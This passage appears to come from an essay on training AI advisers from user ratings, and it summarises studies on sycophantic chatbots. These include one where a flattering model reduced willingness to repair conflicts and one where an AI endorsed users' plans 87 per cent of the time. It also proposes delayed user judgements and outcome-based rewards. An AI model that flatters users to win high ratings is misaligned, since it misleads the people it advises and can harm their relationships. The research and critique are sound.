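*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal advice. Participants rated a flattering model's responses higher than a less flattering model's, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return to it. But they became less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Some participants may have been right not to make peace, so the drop isn't always harmful. Still, a developer who trained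 on the users' ratings would favour the flattering model without learning how it affected their relationships.

Advice can also be rated highly without influencing anyone. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the quality of the AI's advice nearly a standard deviation higher than that of human advice. The AI also endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

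Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. There was no correct amount to donate, so the experiment can't show that either kind of advice was bad. The ratings may partly reflect effort, since the AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65.

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. The researchers concluded that following the advice did not improve participants' well-being. If users rate such advice highly when they receive it, their ratings are a poor measure of whether it helped.

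The objection is a reason to collect better judgements from users, but not to rely on strangers, who don't know the user's circumstances and may also like agreeable replies. A developer could ask the same users a few weeks later whether they were glad they had followed the advice. These answers would cost more to collect, and people sometimes defend a bad decision afterwards, but the answers would at least reflect the advice's consequences. Where users can't easily give such judgements, a developer might measure effects directly. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song et al., 2026) does this by rewarding an AI caregiver when a simulated dementia patient becomes less distressed.

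Advice also affects people other than the user. The woman who quarrelled with her sister can say how long and how frank she wants the reply to be. Her preference carries less weight on whether the reply treats her sister fairly, which an outside rater may judge better.
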